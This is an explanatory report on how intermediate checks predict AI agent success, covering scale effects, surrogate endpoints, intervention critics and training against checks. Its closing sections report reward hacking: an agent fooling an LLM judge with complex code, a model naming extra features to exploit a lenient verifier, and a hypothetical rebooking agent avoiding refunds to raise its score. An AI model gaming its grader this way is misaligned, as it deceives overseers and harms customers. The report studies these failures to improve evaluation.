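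For agents, the method reduces the number of runs that need grading, but the agent must still produce the ungraded ones. It would not help in scBench-Long, where a program can grade the answers but the rubric needs LLM judges. It is more useful when people have to decide whether each run succeeded. They also need to randomly choose which runs to grade. If they graded only rebooking runs that passed the check, they would have no runs that failed it to use in estimating the correction.

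## Comparing models of different scale

The correlation between a check and task success can change a lot when evaluators add or remove models, even if the check means the same thing for every model. If a model passes a check in almost every run, the check's results vary too little to explain much about which runs succeed. Pooling strong and weak models tends to raise the correlation, because strong models usually do better on both the check and the task.

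### Floors and ceilings

Suppose three models attempt the rebooking task. With each of them, a run succeeds 60% of the time if it passes a certain check and 5% of the time if it fails. The models differ only in how often they pass:

| Model | Pass rate | Base rate | Change in estimated chance of success after a pass | After a fail | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2% | 6% | +54 points | −1 point | 0.32 |
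| Medium | 50% | 32.5% | +27.5 points | −27.5 points | 0.59 |
| Strong | 98% | 59% | +1 point | −54 points | 0.16 |

With *q* as the pass rate and *B* as the base rate, the correlation is:

(0.60 − 0.05) × √(*q*(1 − *q*) / (*B*(1 − *B*)))

The square root shrinks when nearly every run passes (a ceiling effect) or nearly every run fails (a floor effect). A failed check lowers the strong model's estimated chance of success from 59% to 5%, a bigger drop than for either of the other models, but an evaluator who saw only the correlations might conclude that the check had stopped working for the strong model.

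When almost all runs pass a check or almost all fail it, one of the two success rates is also hard to measure. In 100 runs by the strong model, only about two fail the check. If both also fail the task, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate after a failed check is 0% to 84%. Getting 50 runs that fail the check would take about 2,500 runs in total (own calculations).

Both extremes appear in *UI2App* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which models receive sets of screenshots from 95 web apps and must build working copies, with no description of how the apps behave. An app passes the executability check if it builds without an error and its home page shows meaningful content. If it fails, the model gets up to three rounds to repair it. An LLM then scores from 0 to 100 how far the app does what its screenshots imply, such as keeping a product in the shopping cart when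 the user changes page. Apps that do not run score zero. On a subset of 45 apps, these interaction scores ranked the six main models in the same order as human annotators who used the apps.

Four sizes of one older model, Qwen2.5-VL, were also tested on that subset. At 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, at most one of the 45 apps ran for each size (2.2%), while at 72 billion, 28 ran (62.2%). With so few running apps, the results for the three smaller sizes provide almost no evidence about whether apps that run also behave correctly. The 7-billion model averaged 1.1 for interaction across all 45 apps, which must come from a single running app that scored about 50, while the 28 running apps from the largest model averaged about 3 (own calculations). A comparison of only the apps that ran would therefore rank the 7-billion model far above the largest because of one app.

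The newer models were closer to the ceiling:

| Model | Apps that ran before repair | After repair | Interaction score, all apps | Interaction score, apps that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.8% | 100% | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 89.5% | 97.9% | 8.1 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 83.2% | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 71.6% | 82.1% | 15.3 | 18.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.7% | 76.8% | 19.7 | 25.6 |
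| GLM-4.6V | 24.2% | 52.6% | 4.6 | 8.7 |

All of Claude's repaired apps ran, so checking whether an app runs cannot separate Claude's good apps from its bad ones. Gemini's apps ran almost as often, but their interaction score was less than a quarter of Claude's.

A rank correlation compares the order of the models on two measures, not their exact scores. Across these six models, the rank correlation between the share of apps that ran and the interaction score is 0.49. Adding the four Qwen2.5-VL models raises it to about 0.87 (own calculations, which mix scores from the 45-app subset with scores from all 95 apps). The correlation rises because the added models are near the bottom on both measures, but the check predicts the order of the other six no better than before.

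### Ranking models and predicting runs

A check can rank models well without predicting which of a model's runs will succeed. The Tool-Genesis benchmark (Xia et al.) tests 14 models on writing tools with repair. Across these models, task success has a rank correlation of about 0.97 with Schema-F1, which measures how similar a model's tool definitions are to the reference ones, and about 0.52 with compliance, which tests only whether the definitions have the required format (own calculations from the benchmark's main table). With only 14 models, the rough 95% intervals are 0.89 to 0.99 for Schema-F1 and about zero to 0.8 for compliance. Six of the models are from the Qwen3 family, so they provide less independent evidence than 14 unrelated models would.

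Average Schema-F1 could therefore help a lot in choosing among models of very different strength, but it is less useful for choosing among the best ones. GPT-5.1, Kimi-K2 and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest task success, in that order, and ranked in the reverse order on Schema-F1, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

None of this shows that a server with a high Schema-F1 is more likely to work than a server with a low one by the same model. These invented results from 100 runs each by three models show how far apart the two questions can be:

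| Model | Runs that pass | Success after a pass | Success after a fail | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 20% |
| B | 50 | 25 of 50 (50%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 50% |
| C | 80 | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 80% |
| All runs pooled | 150 | 93 of 150 (62%) | 57 of 150 (38%) | 50% |

The models' pass rates match their success rates, so the correlation across models is 1. Within each model, however, a run is equally likely to succeed whether it passes or fails the check, so the check doesn't help predict which of a model's runs will succeed. Pooling the runs makes the check look moderately useful, because a run that passed is more likely to have come from model C. SVA, the alignment score that Xia and colleagues proposed, would still rise from 0.04 for model A to 0.64 for model C.

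Differences in task difficulty can create the same illusion. If A, B and C were a hard, a medium and an easy task attempted by one model, the pooled figures would show a relationship that is absent within each task.

The reverse can also happen. Rezaeian and colleagues tested two GPT-5.4 agents on function calling, one that planned and one that did not. Each agent succeeded more often in runs with no invalid call. The planning agent had fewer of these error-free runs but still succeeded far more often overall, so ranking the agents by invalid calls would have put the worse one first.

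### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have developed a theory of this problem. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome they care about, usually because it is available sooner. For example, a cancer trial might measure the time until a tumour grows instead of how long patients survive. For agents, the intermediate check is the surrogate, completing the task is the true endpoint, and replacing one model with another is the treatment.

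Prentice's *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989) proposed a strict definition. A measurement is a surrogate only if a valid test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true endpoint. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, set out four criteria for checking this definition. Applied to agents, they become:

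1. Changing the model changes the pass rate.
2. Changing the model changes the success rate.
3. Runs that pass succeed at a different rate from runs that fail.
4. Among runs with the same check result, the success rate does not depend on the model.

The fourth criterion contains the main idea, that the check captures everything about the change of model that matters for success. The criterion holds in the floors-and-ceilings example, where all three models had the same success rates of 60% and 5%. It fails for models A, B and C, because 20% of A's passing runs succeeded, compared with 80% of C's. It also fails for Rezaeian and colleagues' two agents, because one usually recovered from an invalid call and the other never did.

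These criteria are difficult to apply. Buyse and colleagues point out that researchers who have already shown that a treatment improves survival no longer need a surrogate for it. A test that finds no remaining effect of the treatment may have had too few patients to detect one. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for trial protocols, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

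Buyse and colleagues therefore measure two associations, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The individual-level association is the squared correlation between the surrogate and the true endpoint among patients, after adjusting for the trial and the treatment. The trial-level association measures how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the true endpoint across trials. For agents, the first corresponds to predicting the outcomes of runs within a model, and the second to predicting the difference in success between models.

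A single trial cannot establish the trial-level association because it provides only one pair of effects, and many different lines can pass through one point. Comparing two models has the same limitation. If the larger model's pass rate on a check is 20 percentage points higher and its task success rate is 10 points higher, this does not show that raising the pass rate by another 20 points would raise the success rate by another 10.

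Buyse and colleagues had only four trials of ovarian cancer treatments, too few for their method, so they divided the two larger trials by treatment centre, which gave them 50 groups of patients. Time until the disease progressed was a good surrogate for survival, with an association of 0.94 at the trial level and 0.89 for individuals. In an eye disease trial, the corresponding associations between changes in vision at six months and at one year were only 0.69 and 0.48, so they judged the earlier measurement unreliable. Evaluators with two models could similarly divide a benchmark by type of task and compare the models within each type, although the result would apply only to that pair of models.

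Comparing treatments by a surrogate can mislead even when the surrogate is strongly associated with the true endpoint in individuals. *Criteria for surrogate end points* defines the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves the true endpoint, but the treatment makes the true endpoint worse. This can happen even with surrogates that meet several published definitions. Buyse and colleagues cite encainide and flecainide, two drugs that US regulators approved because they suppressed irregular heart rhythms, but which turned out to be harmful. Similarly, a new rebooking model could make fewer invalid calls but omit the refund more often, and the omitted refunds could do more harm than the reduction in invalid calls does good.

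Tool-Genesis allows a rough trial-level analysis if repair is the treatment and each of the 14 models is a trial. The last column compares the change in each score when a model could repair its work with the change in its task success (all own calculations):

| Score | Rank correlation with task success, with repair | Rank correlation between changes due to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Schema-F1 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
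| Strict unit tests | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Launch rate | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Compliance | 0.52 | 0.02 |

Repair raised task success for all 14 models, but compliance fell for six of them and stayed the same for another. A developer who used compliance to decide whether repair helped would have been wrong about those seven. Changes in Schema-F1 matched changes in task success much better. This is probably partly because servers that did not launch appear to score zero on both measures, and repair made many more servers launch.

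### Comparing runs of the same model on the same task

Evaluators can remove differences between models and tasks by comparing only runs of the same model on the same task. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) does this with published runs from The Tool Decathlon, a benchmark of long tasks that use tools such as email and spreadsheets. The data covers 22 models and 108 tasks, with three runs for nearly every combination. Of the 2,286 combinations with three runs, the model always failed in 1,485 and always succeeded in 286. The other 515 (22.5%) each include at least one success and one failure.

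Lee tested whether successful runs use a more typical set of tools. For each task, the typical set (which Lee calls canonical) contains every tool that appears in more than half of the successful runs. To avoid comparing a run with itself or its close relatives, Lee left out runs by models from the same family. The score for a run is:

adherence = tools in both the run and the typical set / tools in either

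Suppose the typical set for the rebooking task is `get_reservation`, `search_flights`, `change_flight` and `issue_refund`. A run that uses the first three and one unrelated tool has an adherence of 3/5, or 0.6.

Among the 488 model-task combinations with both successful and failed runs and enough data, average adherence was 0.060 higher in successful runs than in failed ones (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077). Average adherence was 0.525 in combinations where the model always failed and 0.665 where it always succeeded, with the mixed combinations in between. Pooling all models and tasks, with these averages weighted by number of runs, gives a gap of about 0.12 (own calculation), so about half of that gap reflects which models and tasks the runs came from.

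The remaining difference is modest. Lee estimates that a 0.060 increase in adherence goes with a 5.3 percentage point rise in the chance of success. In about 40% of the mixed combinations, the successful runs were no more typical than the failed ones. Adherence would also have been a poor early check, because the gap between successful and failed runs was close to zero after 10% of the run and only 0.012, within the margin of error, at the halfway point.

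Lee interprets the result as evidence that drifting away from the typical tools causes failure. The comparison rules out differences in model strength or task difficulty as explanations, but something else that varies between runs could still explain the result. A misread web page might lead an agent both to try unusual tools and to fail, and Lee acknowledges that such an unobserved cause is possible. Low adherence can also be part of the failure itself. In Lee's example of a failed run, GLM-4.6 made 32 more calls to other tools after leaving the typical set and never wrote the required file. The missing call to the file-writing tool both lowered its adherence and left the task incomplete.

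The study doesn't show whether the relationship changes with model scale. Lee reports results by model family, and the gap ranged from 0.004 for DeepSeek models to 0.155 for MiniMax. The mixed tasks also differ between models. Among the tasks a model solved at least once, 47% had mixed outcomes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 100% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two models' gaps could therefore differ because they were measured on different tasks.

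### A study design

To test whether a check predicts success as well for a large model as for a small one, an evaluator should give every model the same tasks, chosen before the main results are known. A small trial run can identify tasks on which most of the models sometimes pass the check and sometimes fail it. Using several sizes from one family makes the models' training more alike, but the family may not include a size whose pass rate is in the useful range. With Qwen2.5-VL, the share of apps that ran rose from about 2% to 62% between one size and the next.

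The agent's tools, instructions, step limit and repair budget should also stay the same. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) defines a task's success probability only for a fixed combination of model, surrounding software and environment. Repair needs particular care because some models benefit from it more than others. In UI2App, every model had the same three rounds of repair, but the share of apps that ran rose by 28 percentage points for GLM-4.6V and by three for Kimi K2.5. Kimi ranked third on this check before repair and fifth afterwards. Evaluators can record the results before and after repair as two separate checks.

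Each model needs several runs of every task, because a task is useful for comparing passing and failing runs only if the model produces both. If a model passes the check 80% of the time, three runs of a task will include both a pass and a failure 48% of the time, and ten runs will include both 89% of the time. At a pass rate of 95%, even ten runs include both only 40% of the time (own calculations).

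For each model, evaluators can calculate the difference in success rate between passing and failing runs of each task, and average these differences. If task *i* has *a*ᵢ passing runs, *b*ᵢ failing runs and a difference of *d*ᵢ, a standard way to weight them is:

within-task gap = Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (*a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ)

A task with five check passes and five check fails has a weight of 2.5, one with eight passes and two fails has a weight of 1.6, and one with ten passes has no weight. Tasks that the model always completes or always fails should stay in the calculation if their check results vary, because the difference of zero is evidence that the check does not matter there. Lee's analysis compared successful runs with failed ones, so it had to leave these tasks out, and its result applies only to tasks with mixed outcomes.

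Results for each model size should include the check's pass rate, the base rate of task success, the success rates after a pass and after a fail, and the within-task gap. Correlations alone would not show why a change occurred. If the correlation falls but both success rates stay the same, the larger model probably passes the check almost every time. If success after a fail rises, the larger model either recovers better from mistakes or makes less serious ones. A rise in success after a pass suggests that the larger model is better at the rest of the task, which fits the finding that fewer of a strong coding model's failures come from not finding the right code.

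These figures need confidence intervals that allow for repeated runs. Milletarì and Kundu give an example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each. Treating the 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the average success rate. The correct figure for performance on tasks of this kind is 7.3 points, about 2.9 times as large, because more runs of the same 20 tasks reveal nothing about other tasks. Their formula for the variance of the average is:

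(variance between tasks + average variance within a task / runs per task) / number of tasks

If the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, running 100 tasks four times each gives a success rate with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for running 20 tasks 20 times each (own calculations). Both designs use 400 runs. More tasks make the success rate more precise, but with fewer runs per task, each task is less likely to have both a pass and a fail, so evaluators have to balance the two.

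Resampling by task is a simple way to get the intervals. A program draws tasks at random, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original set. It keeps every model's runs of each chosen task together, recalculates all the results, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the values form the interval. To find out whether a check works differently for two models, evaluators should apply this method to the difference between the models' gaps. Finding a statistically significant gap for only one model doesn't show that the check works differently, since the two gaps may still be almost equal. Lee resampled combinations of model and task, many of which share a task, so the published interval may be too narrow.

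Evaluators can learn more about why a check predicts success by saving the environment and transcript at the time of the check, then letting the agent continue from that point many times. Repeating this from several passed and several failed states of the same task lets them separate the quality of each state from luck in the later steps. It does not prove that what the check measures affects the outcome, because the states may differ in other ways. To test that, evaluators could correct only the fault that the check found, such as one wrong reservation code, and compare continuations with and without the correction.

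Lee proposed a similar experiment but did not run it, and instead calculated that restarting the least typical third of runs would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This assumes that the new runs would be as typical as successful ones, but a restarted run can drift too. If the restarted runs succeeded as often as the average run in the mixed combinations, their rate would be about 49%, and the gain would be roughly half as large (own calculation).

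Evaluators can also have each model continue from states that the other produced. These invented success rates all come from states that passed the check:

| | Small model continues | Large model continues |
|---|---|---|
| State produced by the small model | 30% | 65% |
| State produced by the large model | 35% | 70% |

Here a pass leads to completion more often with the large model, mainly because that model is better at finishing the task. If the rows differed more than the columns, the small model's passed states would be worse than the large model's, and the check would be missing faults in them. A model may continue less well from another model's reasoning than from its own, so using the saved transcript can complicate the comparison. Giving both models the saved environment and the same neutral summary of the work so far would reduce this problem.

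## Acting on a signal and training against it

The airline in the rebooking task could use a check to predict whether a run will succeed, to decide when to intervene in a run, or to reward the agent during training. Intervening could mean warning the agent or undoing its last action. Evidence that a check works for one of these purposes does not show that it works for the others, because intervening changes the run and training changes the agent, and either change can alter how the check relates to success.

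### Accurate warnings that lower success

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small LLM as a critic that reads an agent's steps and predicts whether the run will fail. The critic predicted failure well on steps from tasks outside its training data, with an AUROC of 0.94. The researchers then let it intervene up to three times per live run, whenever its predicted probability of failure exceeded 60%. In one version, the software undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again. In the other, the action went ahead but the agent received a warning that it might lead to failure.

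The agents attempted three benchmarks. HotPotQA asks questions that require several facts, GAIA tests general assistants on web and tool use, and ALFWorld simulates household chores. These are the success rates without the critic and with the version that undid actions:

| Model | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 53.3% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 23.3% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
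| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.0% | 46.7% → 13.3% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

On HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 lost 26 percentage points and GLM-4.7 lost none, although the critic intervened about equally often for both (2.8 and 2.5 times per task). The critic helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed without it. The largest gain there was 2.8 points, for Qwen-3-8B with warnings.

Every task that the critic caused the agent to fail was one the agent would otherwise have solved within its first two steps. In one task, the agent had to name the star of the sitcom *Roseanne* who appears in *Scream 2*. It had the right answer immediately, but the critic intervened before the agent could submit it. The agent then started searching, which triggered more interventions, and it ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax-M2.1 on HotPotQA, the share of runs that ended with no answer rose from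 3.3% to 46.1%.

The critic was probably less accurate in these runs than its AUROC suggests. The steps used to measure the AUROC came from only 21 tasks. In one pass through 100 HotPotQA questions with Qwen-3-8B, the critic intervened three times on each of 78 questions. Qwen failed 42 of the 100 without the critic, so it could answer at least 36 of those 78 unaided (own calculation). False alarms therefore explain some of the harm. But most failing runs still failed after an intervention, so Vasudev and colleagues estimate that a critic that intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail would have raised success on HotPotQA by just 4 to 8 points.

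### The break-even condition

Stepping in raises the success rate only if it rescues more failing runs than it spoils succeeding ones. Let *p* be the share of runs that fail without intervention, *r* the share of those runs that it rescues, and *d* the share of succeeding runs that it spoils. Then:

change in success rate = *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

This is positive when *pr* > *d* − *pd*. Moving *pd* to the left gives *p*(*r* + *d*) > *d*, so the condition is:

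*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*)

In the pass through 100 questions, the critic turned 7 of Qwen's 42 failures into successes and 11 of its 58 successes into failures, so *r* was 17% and *d* was 19%. At those rates, intervening would have helped only if Qwen failed more than 53% of questions on its own (own calculations). Qwen failed 42%, and the critic reduced its successes from 58 to 54.

A much better predictor can also lower success. Suppose the rebooking agent succeeds in 800 of 1,000 runs, and a critic flags 90% of the runs that would fail but only 10% of those that would succeed. After each flag, the software tells the agent to reconsider. These counts are invented:

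| | Runs | Flagged | Changed by the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have failed | 200 | 180 | 27 rescued |
| Would have succeeded | 800 | 80 | 40 spoiled |

Successes fall from 800 to 787. The warning rescues only 15% of the flagged failures, because it doesn't identify the mistake when an agent has misread the request. It turns half of the flagged successes into failures, because an agent that has found the right flight may abandon it. The break-even condition also applies to the flagged runs alone. At these rates, the warning helps only if more than 77% of them would otherwise fail, and only 69% would. Changing the response to a flag could help more than improving the critic. If the warning spoiled only 8 of the 80 flagged successes, successes would rise to 819.

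Predicting a failure helps prevent it more directly when the software responds by restarting the run. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 rebooking runs, 450 succeeded, including only 5 of the 100 that failed the executability check. If the software restarted those 100 runs and the new attempts succeeded at the usual rate of 45%, the total would rise from 450 to 490. Restarting would help less if the flagged runs were on tasks too hard for the agent, and it could do harm if the first attempt had already paid a refund.

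### Measuring the effect of an intervention

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, with and without the intervention, to estimate *p*, *r* and *d*. In their ALFWorld pilot with Qwen, 89% of runs failed without the critic, which was above the break-even point of 82%. The critic also raised success in the full evaluation.

However, when all three rates come from the same pilot, the condition holds exactly when the pilot's success rate rose, so it is not a separate test. It is more useful for estimating what would happen at a different failure rate, assuming *r* and *d* stay the same. The estimate of *d* was also imprecise, because the agent succeeded only about five times per 50 tasks. Repeating each task would help, because an agent can fail once and succeed the next time without any intervention, and with only a single pair of runs this would look like a rescue.

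*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing runs with the same steps up to the intervention. On 65 tasks in which the agent had been receiving outdated observations, refreshing them raised success by 13.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 23.1). The refresh turned ten failures into successes and one success into a failure (own calculation). But a refresh with its content removed still raised success by 10.8 points, so the new information may not have been the main reason for the gain.

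Agents can correct some errors without help, so detecting an error is not enough to justify intervening. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that agents corrected 725 of 1,403 errors in computer and web tasks on their own. The researchers also trained a system to predict which errors an agent would correct, so that software could intervene only in the others. They did not test whether intervening in those cases helps, and an agent may fail to correct these errors even after a warning.

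### Checks that act before execution

*Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) used a check to choose between actions instead of interrupting the agent. At each step, TMAX-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, proposed eight next actions, and a verifier chose one to execute. The software discarded the other seven, so they did not affect the environment or appear in the agent's history.

On TerminalBench-Lite, a set of command-line tasks, generating more candidate actions helped little without a good way to choose between them. The agent succeeded in 50.00% of runs without a verifier and 68.03% with GPT-5.6 Sol as the verifier. When TMAX-9B itself chose from all eight candidate actions at once, it succeeded in 51.02% of runs. Success rose to 54.76% when it compared the actions two at a time, and to 57.14% when it was also trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons.

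Kang and colleagues take the result as evidence that TMAX-9B already proposes useful actions but does not reliably pick them. Each time GPT-5.6 Sol chose an action, it may also have contributed its own knowledge of how to solve the task, which most intermediate checks could not do. Even after training, the smaller verifier often misjudged the effects of a command. Another LLM reviewed the verifier's disagreements with GPT-5.6 Sol, and 67% of the clear mistakes concerned what a command would do or whether it could run in the current environment.

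A check can also run before the agent starts. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests written workflows that tell an agent which steps to follow. An LLM first lists what each step needs and what it should produce. Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, then tests whether earlier steps supply everything later steps need. The proof assumes that the agent carries out each step correctly.

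All of the workflows had passed an ordinary format check before a further check separated them into those that passed and those that failed. On 50 hard SWE-bench problems, Claude 4.5 Opus succeeded 67.33% of the time with workflows that passed the further check and 56.67% with those that failed it. Five other models averaged 58.27% and 43.47%, respectively.

These averages come from only three passing and three failing workflows, so one unusually good or bad workflow could account for much of the difference. A repair experiment tests more directly whether acting on the check helps. One workflow failed because its steps referred to earlier findings but had no access to the earlier conversation. Adding that conversation raised GPT-5.2's success rate on 50 problems from 52% to 62% (five more solved) and GLM-5's from 48% to 60% (six more).

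Both methods test something closely related to the task, either whether a command is useful at this point or whether a step will have the information it needs. Both also lead to a specific change, whereas the critic's warning only prompted the agent to reconsider. Because they act before execution, they don't disrupt work in progress. Acting early isn't enough by itself, though, since Dual-Loop also checked plans before execution without clearly raising success.

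### How optimising for a check weakens it

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Selecting runs by a check and training an agent on it can both make the check less reliable, but in different ways.

Random errors in a grader can be enough to make selection unreliable. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) had a 1-billion-parameter model write 32 answers to each of 512 school maths questions, then used a grader to choose one answer per question. With a perfect grader, 77% of the chosen answers were correct, compared with 21% for answers picked at random. Reversing 10% of the grader's verdicts at random lowered the figure to 53%, and reversing 30% lowered it to 29%.

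The damage is greatest on hard questions. If only one of the 32 answers is right, a grader with a 10% error rate will wrongly accept about three of the other 31. Choosing among the accepted answers then yields a right answer only about 27% of the time, compared with about 90% if half the answers were right (own calculations). Selection changes neither the model nor the grader's accuracy on each answer, but the chosen answer is more likely than a typical one to have scored highly because of a grading error.

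Training does more lasting damage when the model learns to produce what the check wrongly accepts. Random errors do less harm in training because they don't consistently reward any particular behaviour. If the grader randomly reverses a share *ε* of its verdicts, a correct answer receives an average reward of 1 − *ε* and a wrong answer receives *ε*, so correct answers are still rewarded more if *ε* is below one half. With 10% of verdicts reversed, Hou's two training runs kept 91% and 106% of the improvement from training with the exact grader. Selecting answers with the same faulty grader kept only 57% of the possible improvement.

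A model can learn to exploit a systematic error in the check it is trained against. Suppose the airline rewards its agent for the share of tool calls that run without an error. The agent could learn to repeat `search_flights`, which rarely fails, and avoid `issue_refund`, which sometimes does. Its check score would rise while customers went without refunds. *MUA-RL* (2025), which presents a method for training tool-using agents, notes that developers often reward correct formatting, matching tool names and successful execution. Its method rewards only completion of the whole task, partly to prevent such exploitation.

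An agent can also exploit weaknesses in the grader itself. During training experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, one agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its outputs, which caused the LLM judge to accept wrong results. The developers fixed this by adding a check on output style.

A model may also learn little from a check that is too easy. Hou rewarded a model only for using the correct answer format, which it already did in 94% of its answers before training. Training raised this to 97%, but the model improved only 16% to 30% as much as it did with the exact grader. Choosing between answers by format was no better than choosing at random.

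A check can also become less useful without any training. In Tool-Genesis, a successful launch became a weaker predictor of task completion for some models once they could repair their code.

### Check scores and success during training

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, recorded both process and outcome scores while training an agent to edit film trailers. The agent, built on Qwen3.5-9B, used tools to inspect footage before submitting its work. Its outcome reward for the finished result came from a comparison with the real trailer, from an LLM judge's ratings, or from both, depending on the task. In some versions of the training, a different LLM also rated every turn, and the agent received these ratings as a process reward.

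When the process reward had a constant weight throughout the 50 training updates, it kept rising, but the outcome reward fell after update 30. The agent made more and more tool calls and often used up its budget before submitting anything. In another version, the researchers reduced the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30. They then tested the final models four times on each of 81 tasks from films outside the training set:

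| Training | Overall score | Runs cut off by a limit | Tool calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 1.5% | 61 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.3% | 52 |
| Process reward, constant weight | 0.334 | 44.1% | 166 |
| Process reward, weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 6.2% | 100 |

The process reward seems to have helped early in training and done harm later. Its effect depended on the task. The model trained with a constant weight on this reward scored 0.482 on choosing shots, worse than the untrained model's 0.657. It scored 0.239 on adding sound and transitions, the task that took the most turns, compared with 0.201 for the model trained only on outcomes. Zhao and colleagues tested one final model for each method, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

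Some of those outcome scores relied on an LLM judge, which could be wrong. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided this problem with a task that a program can score exactly. A model had to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked an action by naming which of ten features determined the decision. They trained the model on various imperfect checks and calculated the true score of every answer during training.

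One check tested only whether the features a model named were enough to determine the decision, so naming extra ones never lowered the score. Over 150 steps of training on this check, the average number of features named rose from 6.0 to 7.5. By the end, the model's answers scored 0.94 on the check, but their true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the true score instead raised the true score to 0.87.

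Frequent random errors also did harm. With each feature misread 15% of the time, which affected about 80% of all scores, the true score ended at 0.68 and 0.65 in two runs. A check based on an outdated policy did little damage, with true scores of 0.88 and 0.84. Its scores were often wrong, but it still usually ranked better explanations above worse ones.

Arunkumar and colleagues could identify the risky checks before training by testing them on pairs of explanations with known true scores. The check that the model exploited ranked the worse explanation higher 21% of the time, compared with about 4% or less for the outdated policies they tested. The audit was better at identifying harmful checks than at predicting how much harm they would do. In ten repetitions with different models and settings, training on the exploited check always produced a lower true score than training on the exact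 one, but the gap was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original software.

Training can also remain useful for longer with a better grader. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with a weak LLM grader reached its best result on a separate medical benchmark at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger grader, the model was still improving when training ended.

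### What evidence justifies each use of a gate

A gate needs different evidence depending on what happens after a pass or a fail:

| What evaluators have shown | What they can use the gate for |
|---|---|
| The check correctly detects a broken call or rule, but its relation to success is unknown | Blocking that call and returning the error to the agent |
| Runs by this model on these tasks rarely succeed after failing the check | Stopping runs to save money, or restarting them if a new attempt is safe and likely to do better |
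| The check usually ranks the better of two alternatives for the same task higher | Choosing between candidate actions or finished runs |
| In matched runs, the planned response rescued more runs than it spoiled | Stepping into runs with that response |
| Success on a separate outcome grader rises with the check score during training | Rewarding the agent, for as long as both keep rising |

Stopping a run can at most save money for other attempts, because it can't make that run succeed. Before using a check to stop runs, evaluators should measure what share of successful runs it would stop.

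A gate before an irreversible action can be worthwhile even if it lowers the success rate. The airline might accept a few unfinished bookings to prevent one refund to the wrong customer. It should therefore compare how much harm the gate prevents with how much it causes, not just count the errors prevented and the successes lost. Sending flagged refunds to staff could reduce the number of lost successes, because a person can approve a correct refund without making the agent start again.
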